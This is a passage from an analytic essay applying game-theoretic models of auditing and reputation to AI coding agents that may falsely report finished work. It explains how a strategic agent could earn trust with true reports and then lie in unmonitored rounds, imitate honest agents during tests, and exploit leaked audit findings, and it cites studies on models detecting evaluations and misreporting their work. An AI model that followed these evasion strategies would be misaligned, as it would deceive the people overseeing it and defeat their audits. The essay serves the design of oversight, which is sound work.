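This simplifies to $19x = 1.5$, so about 7.9% of the reports in round one are false. Only strategic agents lie, and they make up 15% of agents, so each lies with probability of about 0.53. A clean audit raises trust to $0.85/0.921$, or about 0.92, which is above 0.9, as assumed in the calculation.

No other equilibrium exists. If a clean audit left trust below 0.9, it would not affect round two, and the company would audit only if at least 10% of the reports were false. But with that many false reports, a clean audit would raise trust to at least 0.94, which contradicts the assumption that trust stays below 0.9.

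| Round one | Probability | Trust in round two | Audit rate in round two | False reports in round two | Loss in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 83.3% | 0.85 | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Clean audit | 15.4% | 0.92 | 0 | 7.7% | 0.77 |
| Audit finds a lie | 1.3% | 0 | 20% | 10% | 1 |

After a clean audit, 7.7% of agents are still strategic, and all of them lie in round two. The company knows this but chooses not to audit again, because an audit would cost 1 and prevent only 0.77 of harm on average.

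Over both rounds, the company expects to lose $10x + 1$, or about 1.79. With commitment it would lose at most 0.4, the cost of auditing 20% of the reports in each round.

### How the second round changes the first

In a single round with a trust of 0.85, the company would audit 20% of reports, and 10% would be false. The prospect of a second round reduces both figures, for different reasons.

The audit rate falls to one in six because a strategic agent values freedom from audits in round two and can obtain it only through a clean audit. An agent that lies and is audited incurs the penalty of 4 and loses the chance to gain 1 later, so the effective penalty is 5. In general, the audit rate in round one is $g/(g+L+g_2)$, where $g_2$ is the value of a safe lie in round two. If $g_2$ were 5 instead of 1, auditing one report in ten would be enough. A larger $g_2$ does not reduce the company's total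 loss, just as a harsher penalty does not in the one-round game, because that loss is $10x+1$ and $x$ does not depend on $g_2$.

The share of false reports falls because the company also audits to learn. When 7.9% of reports are false, an audit prevents only 0.79 of harm in the current round, less than its cost of 1. The remaining 0.21 is the learning motive, the value of better decisions later. After a clean audit, the company knows it can save on audits in round two. Because the company is willing to audit at a lower rate of false reports, strategic agents have to lie less. A company that ignored round two when deciding on audits would tolerate 10% of reports being false in round one and lose about 1.93 overall.

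Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, also find that the wish to learn leads to more monitoring and fewer offenses, and they describe this wish as a source of commitment. Their result depends on the risk changing over time. They point out that if the risk were fixed, a long enough period without detections would convince the verifier that it could stop monitoring for good.

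Neither effect appears when trust starts below 0.81. One clean audit is then not enough to raise trust past 0.9, so round two goes the same way whatever the result of an audit. The two rounds are the one-round game played twice, with a total loss of 2.

When trust starts above 0.9, on the other hand, the learning motive can keep audits going where a single round would have none. Suppose that trust is 0.93, so the company will not audit in round two unless it catches a lie first. A lie caught in round one saves harm of 10 immediately. It also puts the company on its guard, which reduces its loss in round two from 10 to 1. Catching a liar is therefore worth 19 altogether, and audits in round one can pay for themselves as long as more than one agent in 19 is strategic. This moves the trust threshold for round one up to about 0.947. Foresight thus closes more than half of the gap between 0.9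 and 0.98, but only while another round is still to come. (When there is no last round, other equilibria become possible.)

### Building trust and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) is a well-known precedent for the strategic agent's conduct in this game. It models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and Sobel identifies when it benefits the adviser to "cash in" on that reputation. The model assumes that a good adviser always tells the truth. A bad adviser, whose interests are opposed to the listener's, sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it, as Morris explains. Sobel sees this as a reason long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. While the bad adviser is building its reputation,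 the listener receives good advice from either type.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, use methods from Kreps and Wilson to analyze a political example of this pattern. In each of five periods, a board hires one of two candidates. The safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. The riskier one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board prefers and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its preference, so for a single period it would hire the safe candidate. Over five periods, it hires the riskier candidate for the first four. If he secretly prefers the opposite policy, he follows the board's for three periods, chooses between the two with equal probability in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth. The board's trust stays at one third for the first three periods because he would behave the same way whichever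 policy he preferred. If he also follows the board's policy in the fourth period, trust rises to one half, and the board chooses at random between the two candidates for the last period.

The board can see the candidate's policy every period without paying for an audit, and the listener in the repeated advice games that followed Sobel's also learns the truth after acting. Learning the truth this way gives a strategic agent a much stronger reason to behave well early on. Suppose that in the two-round game the truth about each report came out without an audit before the next round. A true first report could then be certain to free the agent from audits in round two. Waiting until round two to lie would be worth as much as lying at once, so the agent would be willing to tell the truth in round one without any audits. When the company has to pay for audits to learn the truth, only one true report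 in six earns the agent any trust.

Sobel's adviser and the coding agent in the example can exploit their reputation only until someone discovers a lie. This changes when honest agents make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose information is unreliable, and finds that opportunists can mislead others repeatedly without being fully found out, because a listener who discovers a false statement cannot tell whether it was a lie or an error. If, say, 5% of an honest coding agent's reports were wrong by mistake and 55% of a strategic agent's were false, then finding one false report would lower the company's trust from 0.85 to 0.34, and the agent could still regain trust.

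An agent in that position can repeat the cycle. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy with two thresholds, similar to a shop's rule for reordering stock. The sender reports low quality truthfully until trust reaches the upper threshold. It then passes off low quality as high until trust drops below the lower threshold, when it returns to truthful reporting to rebuild trust.

The size of the tasks also matters. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, cite a loan model in Sobel's paper as an early example of a relationship whose stakes start small and grow. In their own model, the party receiving the advice has hidden motives. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes grow by a constant factor each period, so that future gains are always just enough to keep this party behaving well. A company might likewise start a new coding agent on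 minor tasks. But larger tasks raise the trust threshold. If a false report on the next task would do harm of 50 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.98, and the agent that had earned a trust of 0.92 on small tasks would face audits again.

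## Long relationships with an agent of fixed but unknown honesty

In the two-round example, a strategic agent told the truth in round one so that it could lie safely in round two. Many relationships have no fixed last round. For these, Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct an equilibrium in which a strategic agent repeatedly earns its reward for honesty. The verifier monitors only some rounds, and the agent lies only in unmonitored ones.

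Their model concerns grants. In the auditing problem, the grant administrator is the verifier and the agency it funds is the agent. Carrying out the funded project, which the model calls "implement", corresponds to reporting truthfully, and diverting the money corresponds to reporting falsely. Funding the agency corresponds to employing the agent for another round.

### Three choices and two cutoffs

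In each round the verifier has three choices:

- It can do without the agent, which costs and earns nothing.
- It can employ the agent without audits, at a cost of $k$.
- It can employ the agent under an audit program. This costs a further $c$, and the program audits the report with probability $\tau$.

A truthful report is worth $b$ to the verifier and a false one is worth nothing. A strategic agent gains $R$ from a false report and keeps it even if an audit exposes the lie. There is no fine, so an agent caught lying loses only its future employment. Before acting, the agent sees whether the program is on but not whether its report will be audited. Both sides discount the future by a factor $\beta$ (written $\delta$ in the first section), and the agent's type never changes.

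In the equilibrium, the verifier's choice depends only on its current trust $p$. Two cutoffs divide the range:

$$p_H = 1-\frac{c}{b}, \qquad p_L = p_H\cdot\frac{k+c}{b+\beta\tau\,\frac{b-k-c}{1-\beta}}.$$

At or below $p_L$, the verifier does not use the agent. Between the cutoffs, it runs the program in every round. Above $p_H$, the trust threshold, it uses the agent without audits from then on. At exactly $p_H$, it decides by lottery.

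Suppose that $b=1$, $k=0.5$, $c=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$ and $\tau=0.5$, and that trust starts at 0.5. The cutoffs are then about 0.19 and 0.9, so the verifier starts with the program on. If it could not audit, the agent would be worth nothing to it, because half of the reports would be true and employing the agent costs 0.5. With the program, the relationship has a discounted value of 1.74, all of which comes from the learning motive. The verifier expects to lose about 0.04 a round until the first audit, and it accepts this loss to find out whether the agent is worth keeping.

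### The first audit

Between the cutoffs, a strategic agent reports truthfully with probability

$$m(p)=\frac{p\,(1-p_H)}{(1-p)\,p_H},$$

which is 0.11 in the example. Honest agents always report truthfully, so about 56% of all reports are true, and a clean audit raises trust from 0.5 to exactly 0.9. An audit that finds a lie reduces trust to zero and ends the relationship. Without an audit, trust stays at 0.5 and the next round is the same. The first audit comes after two rounds on average.

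A clean audit must leave the agent exactly at the threshold, because no other outcome is consistent. Let $R=1$. A strategic agent that tells the truth gives up 1 now to secure its future in the half of cases where an audit follows. This is worthwhile only if its position after a clean audit is worth at least $1/(\beta\tau)$, or 2.22. Below the threshold, its position is worth only 1.82, the value of lying until an audit catches it. Above the threshold, where audits have stopped for good, its position is worth 10.

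A clean audit must raise trust to exactly 0.9, where the agent's position has to be worth exactly 2.22. If strategic agents told the truth so often that a clean audit left trust below 0.9, passing would be worth only 1.82, too little to keep them honest, and they would all lie. If they lied so often that a clean audit raised trust above 0.9, passing would be worth 10, and they would all tell the truth. Each case contradicts its own assumption about how often the agents lie.

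### Unmonitored rounds as a reward

The lottery at the threshold gives the position this value. At a trust of 0.9, the program secures a truthful report from the one agent in ten that would otherwise lie. That is worth 0.1 to the verifier on average, which is also what the program costs, so the verifier is willing to leave the choice to chance. It switches the program off in a share of rounds

$$\theta=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta\tau},$$

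or 22% in the example. When the program is on, a strategic agent tells the truth and gains nothing. When it is off, the agent lies and gains 1. Its position is therefore worth $\theta/(1-\beta)$, and setting this equal to $1/(\beta\tau)$ gives the formula. The agent is honest in monitored rounds because honesty preserves its access to unmonitored ones.

A strategic agent that has reached the threshold can pass every audit forever. Over 1,000 rounds, it would pass about 389 audits while lying in about 222 unmonitored rounds. An honest agent would have the same proportions of clean audits, monitored rounds without an audit, and unmonitored rounds, so the verifier can't tell the two apart and trust stays at 0.9. The verifier knows that one in ten agents with such a record lies whenever the program is off, and it continues to audit because the threat of exposure keeps that agent truthful the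 rest of the time.

A more patient agent needs a smaller reward. At $\beta=0.99$, one unmonitored round in 50 is enough. At $\beta=0.6$, even leaving every round unmonitored would be too small a reward, and the equilibrium breaks down. The reward would not work on a learned agent whose training scored each task separately.

The idea of rewarding compliance with freedom from inspection is older. Regulators had noticed that firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988, and *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes and refines it. The regulator divides firms into a target group, which it inspects often, and a group it inspects less or not at all. A firm leaves the target group only when an inspection finds it in compliance. In Friesen's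 version, the regulator moves firms back into the target group at random and never inspects firms outside it, so firms comply only while they are targets.

Suppose the fine is 10 and, each round, the regulator inspects half of the target group and moves half of the other firms back into it. With a discount factor of 0.9, Friesen's formulas imply that a targeted firm will comply at a cost of up to 9.1 per round, although the expected fine is only 5. The difference is the value of the uninspected rounds the firm can earn by complying. These rounds are valuable only because the firm can violate the rules in them, so the scheme has no advantage for a regulator that wants full compliance.

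Friesen's regulator fixes its scheme in advance, but Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's verifier can commit only to the current round, which limits when it can give the reward. Suppose it announced the 22% lottery from the start, at a trust of 0.5. If strategic agents believed the announcement, they would tell the truth whenever the program was on. But the program costs 0.1 a round and would then secure truthful reports from them worth 0.5 on average, so the verifier would switch it on in every round and the agents would never receive their reward. If the verifier could bind itself to the lottery, the relationship would be worth 3.11 instead of 1.74. The lack of commitment therefore leads to too many audits here, whereas in the earlier examples it led to too few.

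### Why cheaper audits can reduce truthful reporting

If the cost of the program falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the verifier is better off but receives fewer truthful reports in the long run. The table shows both cases for a starting trust of 0.5. Its long-run figures are averages per round over all agents, including those the verifier has dropped.

| | Program costs 0.1 | Program costs 0.05 |
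|---|---|---|
| Trust threshold $p_H$ | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Strategic agent's chance of passing the first audit | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Share of agents kept on | 0.556 | 0.526 |
| Truthful reports | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| Cost of employing agents | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| Cost of the program | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| Verifier's net gain | 0.222 | 0.237 |
| Value of the relationship at the start | 1.74 | 1.89 |

The figures for truthful reports follow from Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's theorem on long-run outcomes, which allows for three kinds of agent. Half of the agents are honest and report truthfully in every round. At the higher cost, another 5.6% are strategic agents that passed their first audit, and they tell the truth in 78% of rounds. The remaining 44.4% were caught and no longer report. The share of truthful reports is therefore 0.5 + 0.056 × 0.78, or 0.543. At the lower cost, only 2.6% of agents are strategic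 and still employed, which gives 0.520.

A cheaper program is worth running at higher levels of trust, so the threshold rises. A clean audit must then be stronger evidence of honesty to raise trust to the threshold, which is possible only if fewer strategic agents pass. All honest agents stay on, so the entire fall in truthful reports comes from strategic agents that lose their place but would have told the truth in most rounds.

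Dropping strategic agents does not leave the verifier worse off. At the threshold, the truthful reports that the program secures from them are worth exactly what the program costs, which is 0.043 a round in one case and 0.020 in the other. Each strategic agent dropped also saves 0.5 a round in employment costs. The remaining agents' reports are slightly more reliable, with 98.9% true compared with 97.8% before. Cheaper audits lead to fewer audits in the long run (0.205 a round instead of 0.216), because fewer agents are left to audit.

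This comparison applies to agents whose starting trust lies between the cutoffs at both costs. Lowering the audit cost also lowers $p_L$, from 0.193 to 0.173. An agent with a starting trust of 0.18 would be given no work at the higher cost but would be given some at the lower one, so truthful reporting increases for such agents.

Better detection has a different effect. If the program audited every report for the same cost of 0.1, the threshold would stay at 0.9 and the same share of strategic agents would pass. But the reward they need would halve, to 11% of rounds, and truthful reports would rise to 0.549. If every extra audit has to be paid for, the verifier may lose from auditing more. With a price of 0.2 per audit and a starting trust of 0.7, raising the audit probability from 50% to 60% increases truthful reports from 0.76 to 0.78 per round but lowers the value of the relationship from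 2.87 to 2.82. A company that judged its audits only by the number of true reports could therefore overestimate or underestimate their value.

### What changes if the agent cannot see the program

All of this assumes that the agent sees whether the program is on before it acts. Suppose the verifier kept the lottery but hid the result until the agent had reported. The agent could no longer lie only in unmonitored rounds. A lie would still gain it 1, and since the program would be on only 78% of the time, the expected loss from exposure would be 0.78, so the agent would lie in every round.

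The verifier's incentives would change too. A program the agent can't see has no effect on the current report, and in this model an audit recovers nothing once the agent has lied, so the verifier would pay for the program only to learn the agent's type. If strategic agents always told the truth, audits would reveal nothing about type, and the verifier would not pay for the program. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov show that their equilibrium no longer holds when the agent can't see the program, and they leave open what would replace it.

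Their equilibrium also needs audits that never err. Suppose re-run tests sometimes flag a true report as false. At the threshold, both types report truthfully in monitored rounds, so a bad finding is equally likely from either type and does not change the verifier's trust. The verifier then has no reason to drop the agent, so a strategic agent risks nothing by lying. Full honesty in monitored rounds breaks down, though partial honesty might survive. Inconclusive audits are less of a problem. If half of the audits produced no verdict, the equilibrium would have the same form, but the share of unmonitored rounds would double to 44%.

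Language models fit neither assumption about visibility perfectly. Ghosh found that telling one model an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut its cheating from 22 to 8 of 60 tasks, but in a further test none of the four remaining cheats moved to a channel falsely described as unrecorded. Models also pick up unintended clues. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest. The study tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use when asked, not whether they act on the difference, and a verifier that audits ordinary work after the fact may leave fewer clues.

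A verifier can benefit greatly from an agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer that can test an AI system before using it but cannot punish it. If the system can tell tests from real use, a misaligned one behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, so the tests are useless. The developer can do better by making tests look like real tasks and erasing the system's memory between them. A misaligned system must then behave the same way in tests and in real use, and it gains nothing from being used if it always behaves well.

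Suppose such a system gains 1 by misbehaving in real use, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets nothing if the developer never uses it. With ten tests, its best strategy is to behave well with probability 5/11 each time, which gives it a less than 1 in 2,500 chance of passing them all. The developer doesn't need to commit to using the system after ten clean tests, because it will want to anyway. If the developer can commit, screening with enough tests still works when the system has partial information about which tasks are real, as long as no clue ever proves that a task is real. But if the system remembers its earlier tasks and the developer cannot commit, testing doesn't benefit the developer. To keep the system unsure whether a task is real, the developer would sometimes have to release it after too little testing, and the developer would refuse when the time came.

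*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) examines a drawback of hiding the verifier's effort. In its model, a firm does not see how hard the inspector is trying and infers the strength of enforcement from past audits. The inspector may be able to choose its effort, or it may lack capacity and audit at a low fixed rate. Every round without an audit makes the firm think a lack of capacity is more likely. Suppose the two kinds of inspector are equally likely at first, and that the capable one audits 50% of the time and the other 10%. After five rounds without an audit, the firm puts the chance of weak capacity at 95%, and the audit rate it expects has fallen from 30% to 12%. Under Lukyanov's conditions, a long enough run of rounds without an audit leads every strategic firm to violate the rules, even though a capable inspector is trying its hardest. A clean audit can reverse this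 effect because it shows that the inspector can audit. A visible program like that of Ablyatifov and Lukyanov avoids the problem because the agent never has to guess how strong enforcement is.

### Strong tests and imitation

A verifier may also want to choose how thorough its tests are, which a program with a fixed audit probability does not allow. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) gives the verifier this choice. An employer has a worker on probation and can hire, fire or continue testing at any moment. A good worker always makes an effort, while a bad worker can shirk at no cost or imitate a good one at a cost of $e$ per unit of time. As in the grant model, the worker sees the test before deciding whether to make an effort.

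The employer can look for two kinds of evidence. Passes arrive at a rate $\lambda_{\text{pass}}$, only if the worker makes an effort, and lead to hiring. Failures arrive at a rate $\lambda_{\text{fail}}$, only if the worker shirks, and lead to firing. An audit that can only expose a lie can produce failures but not passes.

Let $H$ be the value to the bad worker of being hired, $F$ the value of being fired, and $V$ the value of its current position on probation. Imitation gives it a chance of a pass, which would improve its position by $H-V$, and protects it from a failure, which would worsen its position by $V-F$. It continues to shirk only if

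$$\lambda_{\text{pass}}(H-V)+\lambda_{\text{fail}}(V-F)\le e.$$

If the employer tests harder than this, the bad worker imitates the good one, both produce the same results, and the employer learns nothing from the test about the worker's type. Cetemen and Dilmé call this limit an information budget. The employer in their model cares only about the worker's type and so doesn't benefit from imitation. An auditor does, because a strategic agent that imitates an honest one reports truthfully. But imitation limits what the auditor can learn in the same way, as in the earlier example where audits that deterred every lie left trust unchanged.

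The employer usually spends the whole budget looking for one kind of evidence, either failures or passes. Looking for failures is better when the bad worker's prospects are poor, because the worker then has little to lose from a failure and the employer can search intensively. When the worker's prospects are good, it has less to gain from a pass, so the employer can look for passes instead.

Whether the employer is looking for failures or passes, its testing weakens as time goes by without one. If it is looking for failures and finds none, it becomes more confident in the worker. A bad worker then has more to lose and a stronger reason to imitate a good one, so the employer has to test more gently to prevent this. If the employer is looking for passes and finds none, it trusts the worker less. This worsens the bad worker's position and makes a pass more tempting, so the employer again has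 to test more gently. Testing therefore weakens because of what the bad worker stands to gain or lose, even if the employer remains as interested in testing.

One of the paper's examples shows the size of the effect. Being hired is worth 1 to the worker and being fired −1. A good worker is worth 1 to the employer and a bad one −1. Imitation costs 1.6 per unit of time and probation costs the employer 0.25. The discount rate is 1. An employer whose trust starts at 0.5 looks for passes at a rate of 1.27. If none arrives, the rate falls to 1.11 by the time trust reaches 0.34. At that point the employer looks for both kinds of evidence at a rate of 0.8 each, trust stops changing, and probation continues until a result arrives.

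### Constant testing under commitment

An employer that can commit keeps its test constant for as long as probation lasts. At a trust of 0.5 in the same example, its best plan is to look only for passes, at a rate of 1.6, forever, and never to fire the worker. This test is stronger than the one it could use without commitment, because a bad worker that knows it will never be fired has a position worth zero instead of something negative, so a pass tempts it less. The plan is worth about 0.135 to the employer, against about 0.105 without commitment. However, the employer must keep paying for probation even after a long wait for a pass has made it almost certain that the worker is bad, when it would much rather fire the worker.

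The opposite case is closer to auditing. When trust starts at 30% and the maximum test rate is 4, the employer's best plan with commitment is to look for failures at the full rate of 4 and for passes at a rate of 0.44. If neither appears, trust rises to 94% after one unit of time and to 99.8% after two. The employer still waits for a pass before hiring, which takes a good worker 2.25 units of time on average, and keeps testing at the same rates until then.

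Once the employer is confident in the worker, further testing is wasteful because it would reveal almost nothing new. But if the employer hired the worker as soon as it felt confident, a bad worker would only have to imitate a good one until then. The employer removes this reward for imitation by waiting for a pass however confident it becomes, so it can search hard for failures from the start.

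## Agents and conditions that change over time

The grant agency and the worker on probation never change type, so whatever an audit reveals about them stays true. A learned agent can change because its developer can retrain it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a model that passed its safety tests at release may not be the same model a month later. Developers update models without renaming them, and businesses train them further for special tasks. Either change can alter behavior well outside the task that prompted it.

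### Why past audits lose value

Customers often can't tell that a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer version-specific names, but only two publish which versions their general names currently point to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one the company evaluated. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been in use since May 2024 and has pointed to several versions in that time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same access point, two months apart, and found that its behavior in long conversations with troubled users had completely reversed.

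A model can also behave differently because its conditions have changed. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in another tool. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With its reasoning switched off, the same model gave worse answers the more harmful advice it had seen. Kaplan tested for self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, not for false work reports. Still, a company that audits an agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could miss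 false reports that appear only with reasoning off.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. The overall rate of such episodes fell over time, but inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work made up a growing share of them. Audit results from a year ago could therefore make today's agent look better or worse than it is.

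Suppose that six clean audits have raised the company's trust in its coding agent to 0.94, above the threshold of 0.9, and that the company has stopped auditing. Each week there is a 2% chance that an update turns an honest agent strategic, and a 2% chance that it turns a strategic agent honest. Without new evidence, trust moves 4% of the way toward 0.5 every week. It falls to 0.92, then 0.91, then 0.89 in the third week, so auditing is worthwhile again. After 17 weeks, half of the trust gained from the audits is gone. The effect of a bad finding fades at the same rate, so trust in an agent caught lying no longer stays at zero forever.

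Change can therefore keep a relationship from settling into permanent trust or distrust. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists changing types among the mechanisms economists have used to explain how reputations can last.

### Periods of high and low risk

Che and colleagues study what a verifier should do when the risk of false reports switches between high and low without being observed. Agents have opportunities to gain from a false report only when risk is high. For the company with the coding agent, risk might be high when the current version of the model, or the current kind of task, allows shortcuts that look like finished work.

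Let $s$ be the verifier's suspicion, its probability that risk is high. Trust is $1-s$. As long as no audit catches a lie, suspicion changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \rho_L(1-s) - \rho_H s - s(1-s)\lambda x y.$$

- The first term raises suspicion, because a low-risk period may have ended. Low risk turns into high risk at rate $\rho_L$.
- The second term lowers it, because a high-risk period may have ended. This happens at rate $\rho_H$.
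- The third term is what the verifier learns from clean audits. In a high-risk period, opportunities to lie arise at rate $\lambda$, agents take a share $x$ of them, and the verifier audits a share $y$ of reports. Audits would then catch lies at rate $\lambda x y$, so catching none is evidence that risk is low. The factor $s(1-s)$ makes this evidence count most when the verifier is unsure.

A caught lie raises suspicion to 1 at once, because lies are possible only when risk is high.

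Without audits, suspicion settles at $\rho_L/(\rho_L+\rho_H)$, the long-run share of time that risk is high. If the verifier audits everything and catches nothing, suspicion settles at a lower but still positive level, because a new high-risk period could begin at any time.

Suppose high-risk and low-risk periods each last a month on average. High-risk periods bring four opportunities to lie per month, an undetected lie does harm of 1, and auditing every report costs 1.5 a month. An audit that catches a lie prevents the harm. Assume for now that agents lie at every opportunity. Suspicion then settles at 0.5 without audits, and at 0.19 if every report is audited and no lies are caught.

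Che and colleagues compare three policies. Under the static policy, the verifier ignores past findings and always puts the chance of high risk at 0.5. Without audits, lies would do an average of 2 in harm a month, so the verifier audits everything and loses 1.5 a month. Under the myopic policy, the verifier updates its suspicion $s$, the estimated chance of high risk, after each finding. It audits only when the immediate harm prevented, $4s$, is at least the audit cost of 1.5, which means $s$ must be at least 0.375. Under the optimal policy, the verifier also counts the value of what it learns from an audit.

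### Why the myopic verifier gains nothing from its data

The myopic verifier uses its findings, but in the long run it does no better than a verifier that ignores them.

After catching a lie, the myopic verifier has a suspicion of 1 and audits everything, losing 1.5 a month. If it catches no further lies, its suspicion falls to 0.375 and stays there. Below that level auditing is not worthwhile, but without audits suspicion would drift back up toward 0.5 and the verifier would have to resume. It therefore audits about 27% of reports, just enough for the reassurance from clean audits to cancel the upward drift. (In practice it would switch rapidly between auditing and not auditing.) At 0.375, the verifier loses 1.5 a month on average whether it audits everything or nothing. It thus loses 1.5 a month both before and after reaching that level, exactly as much as under the static policy.

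Data would save the verifier money if suspicion fell so low that skipping an audit was clearly cheaper than carrying it out. Only audits can lower suspicion that far, but the myopic verifier cuts back on them as soon as they cost more than they save.

The result changes if lies also come to light without audits, for instance because a user notices that a feature doesn't work. Suspicion can then fall without audits when nobody complains. In the example, the myopic policy beats the static one once more than 27% of unaudited lies are discovered anyway. This may help explain a success that Che and colleagues mention. New York City's inspectors used to follow up the most serious complaints about illegally divided apartments, and 13% of their visits ended in an order to vacate. The figure rose above 70% after the city began to predict violations from its combined records. The city could learn from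 complaints and other municipal records, not only from its own inspections.

### Holding suspicion at a lower level

Under the optimal policy, the verifier keeps auditing even after its audits cost more than the harm they prevent. In the example, a patient verifier that wants the lowest average loss audits everything until suspicion has fallen to about 0.29. It then audits just over half of all reports, which holds suspicion at that level until the verifier catches a lie. Full auditing at this point prevents only 1.14 of harm a month, 0.36 less than it costs, but the value of learning from the audits makes up the difference. Each audit the verifier skips now saves it money, and its average loss falls from 1.5 to 1.42 a month.

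Stopping audits altogether would save more of them for a short time, but suspicion would drift back toward 0.5 and the verifier would lose the information it had gained from earlier audits. Pushing suspicion even lower wouldn't help either, because holding it near 0.19 would require auditing almost every report, leaving hardly any audits to skip.

Audits can stop for good even in a changing environment. This happens if agents rarely lie, because suspicion without audits then settles below the optimal cutoff. If lies are very common and audits are cheap enough, suspicion never falls to the cutoff and the verifier audits every report. The three policies lead to the same long-run behavior in both cases, so audit data have lasting value only when the rate of lying is in between.

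Che and colleagues also sketch a method for a verifier that must divide a fixed auditing capacity among several kinds of task. For each kind, the verifier calculates the highest audit cost that would still make an audit worthwhile, and it audits the kind with the highest figure. Clean audits lower a kind's figure, while the figures for neglected kinds may rise, so the verifier eventually returns to them. The method is an approximation, but it keeps the verifier from permanently ignoring a kind of task because it once looked safe.

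### The learning motive as a source of commitment

So far the agents have lied at every opportunity. Now suppose they choose whether to lie, and the deterrence rate is 30%. The agents do not see what earlier audits found, so they lie with the same probability $x$ however suspicious the verifier currently is. The table applies Che and colleagues' formulas to the patient verifier and adds a verifier that can commit to an audit rate just above 30%.

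| | Static | Myopic | Optimal | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opportunities in which agents lie | 75% | 82% | 63% | 0 |
| Average audit rate | 30% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Cost of audits per month | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Harm from undetected lies per month | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Total loss per month | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.24 | 0.45 |

In the first three columns, an agent that lies faces a 30% chance of an audit. The static column repeats the one-round game. The myopic verifier spends less because it concentrates its audits in high-risk periods, but agents then lie more often, and the extra harm exactly cancels the saving.

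The learning motive reduces lying even though nobody forces the verifier to keep auditing. Suppose agents lied in 82% of cases to a verifier with the optimal policy. This verifier would value the information from an audit as well as the immediate benefit, so it would audit more than the myopic verifier, and a lie would face more than a 30% chance of an audit. Agents would then lie less, which would make audits less valuable, and the verifier would cut them back until the chance was 30% again. By then agents would lie in only 63% of cases.

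The learning motive is a weak substitute for commitment in this example. It reduces the monthly loss by 0.26, about a quarter of the 1.05 that full commitment would save. But it does make harsher penalties reduce lying under the optimal policy, whereas under the static and myopic policies, as in the one-round game, they only reduce auditing.

### Agents that can track the verifier's belief

The advantage disappears if agents know as much as the verifier. They can calculate the verifier's suspicion from only the dates of the lies it has caught, because suspicion changes predictably between catches. The firm in Lukyanov's model also tracks its inspector, but it needs to know when audits took place, including those that found nothing.

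Agents with this knowledge adjust their lying to the verifier's suspicion at each moment. Immediately after a catch, when suspicion is 1, they lie in 37.5% of cases. At a suspicion of 0.5 they lie in 75%, and at 0.375 or below they always lie. Multiplying the suspicion by the rate of lying gives 0.375 at every level from 0.375 up, so an audit is always worth exactly what it costs. The verifier audits 30% of reports whether its suspicion is high or moderate. Nothing it could learn would save it money, so the learning motive is worth nothing. Che and colleagues prove that all three policies then lead to the same total loss, which is 1.5 a month in the example. (For the optimal policy, the proof covers equilibria in which the audit rate jumps at only finitely many levels of suspicion.)

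A verifier that relies on the learning motive should therefore keep its findings private. This could be difficult for a company that uses coding agents because, as Yang and colleagues note, an agent that resumes a task in a fresh session depends on records of the earlier work. If those records mention that someone re-ran the tests and found a false report, the agent has part of the data it needs.

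### Many short-lived agents, or one model in many sessions

Che and colleagues assume a population of agents so large that each opportunity to lie goes to a different agent, which is unlikely ever to have another. An agent therefore considers only its chance of being caught now, not the effect of its lie on future audits. This rules out the strategies of the earlier sections, in which an agent tells the truth to earn a period without audits.

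A language model that a company runs in separate sessions might resemble such a population. This is an inference from the assumptions of the paper's model, not a result in the paper, which is about cases such as tax schemes and network security. The resemblance is closest when each session contains one task and one report, nothing carries over to the next session, and training has scored each task separately. Such a language model has no reason to protect its standing for later tasks, and it has no information about the verifier's recent findings unless its instructions include it.

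The resemblance is weaker in other respects. Sessions of the same model share their weights, so retraining after a caught lie changes all of them at once, whereas a regulator that fines one firm leaves the others as they were. Within a long session, an agent may submit several reports and see which ones the auditor questions. And if training rewards results over many tasks, the model may learn to protect its reputation even when each session starts without memory. In these cases, it is more accurate to treat the agent as long-lived.

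### An agent that must maintain its quality

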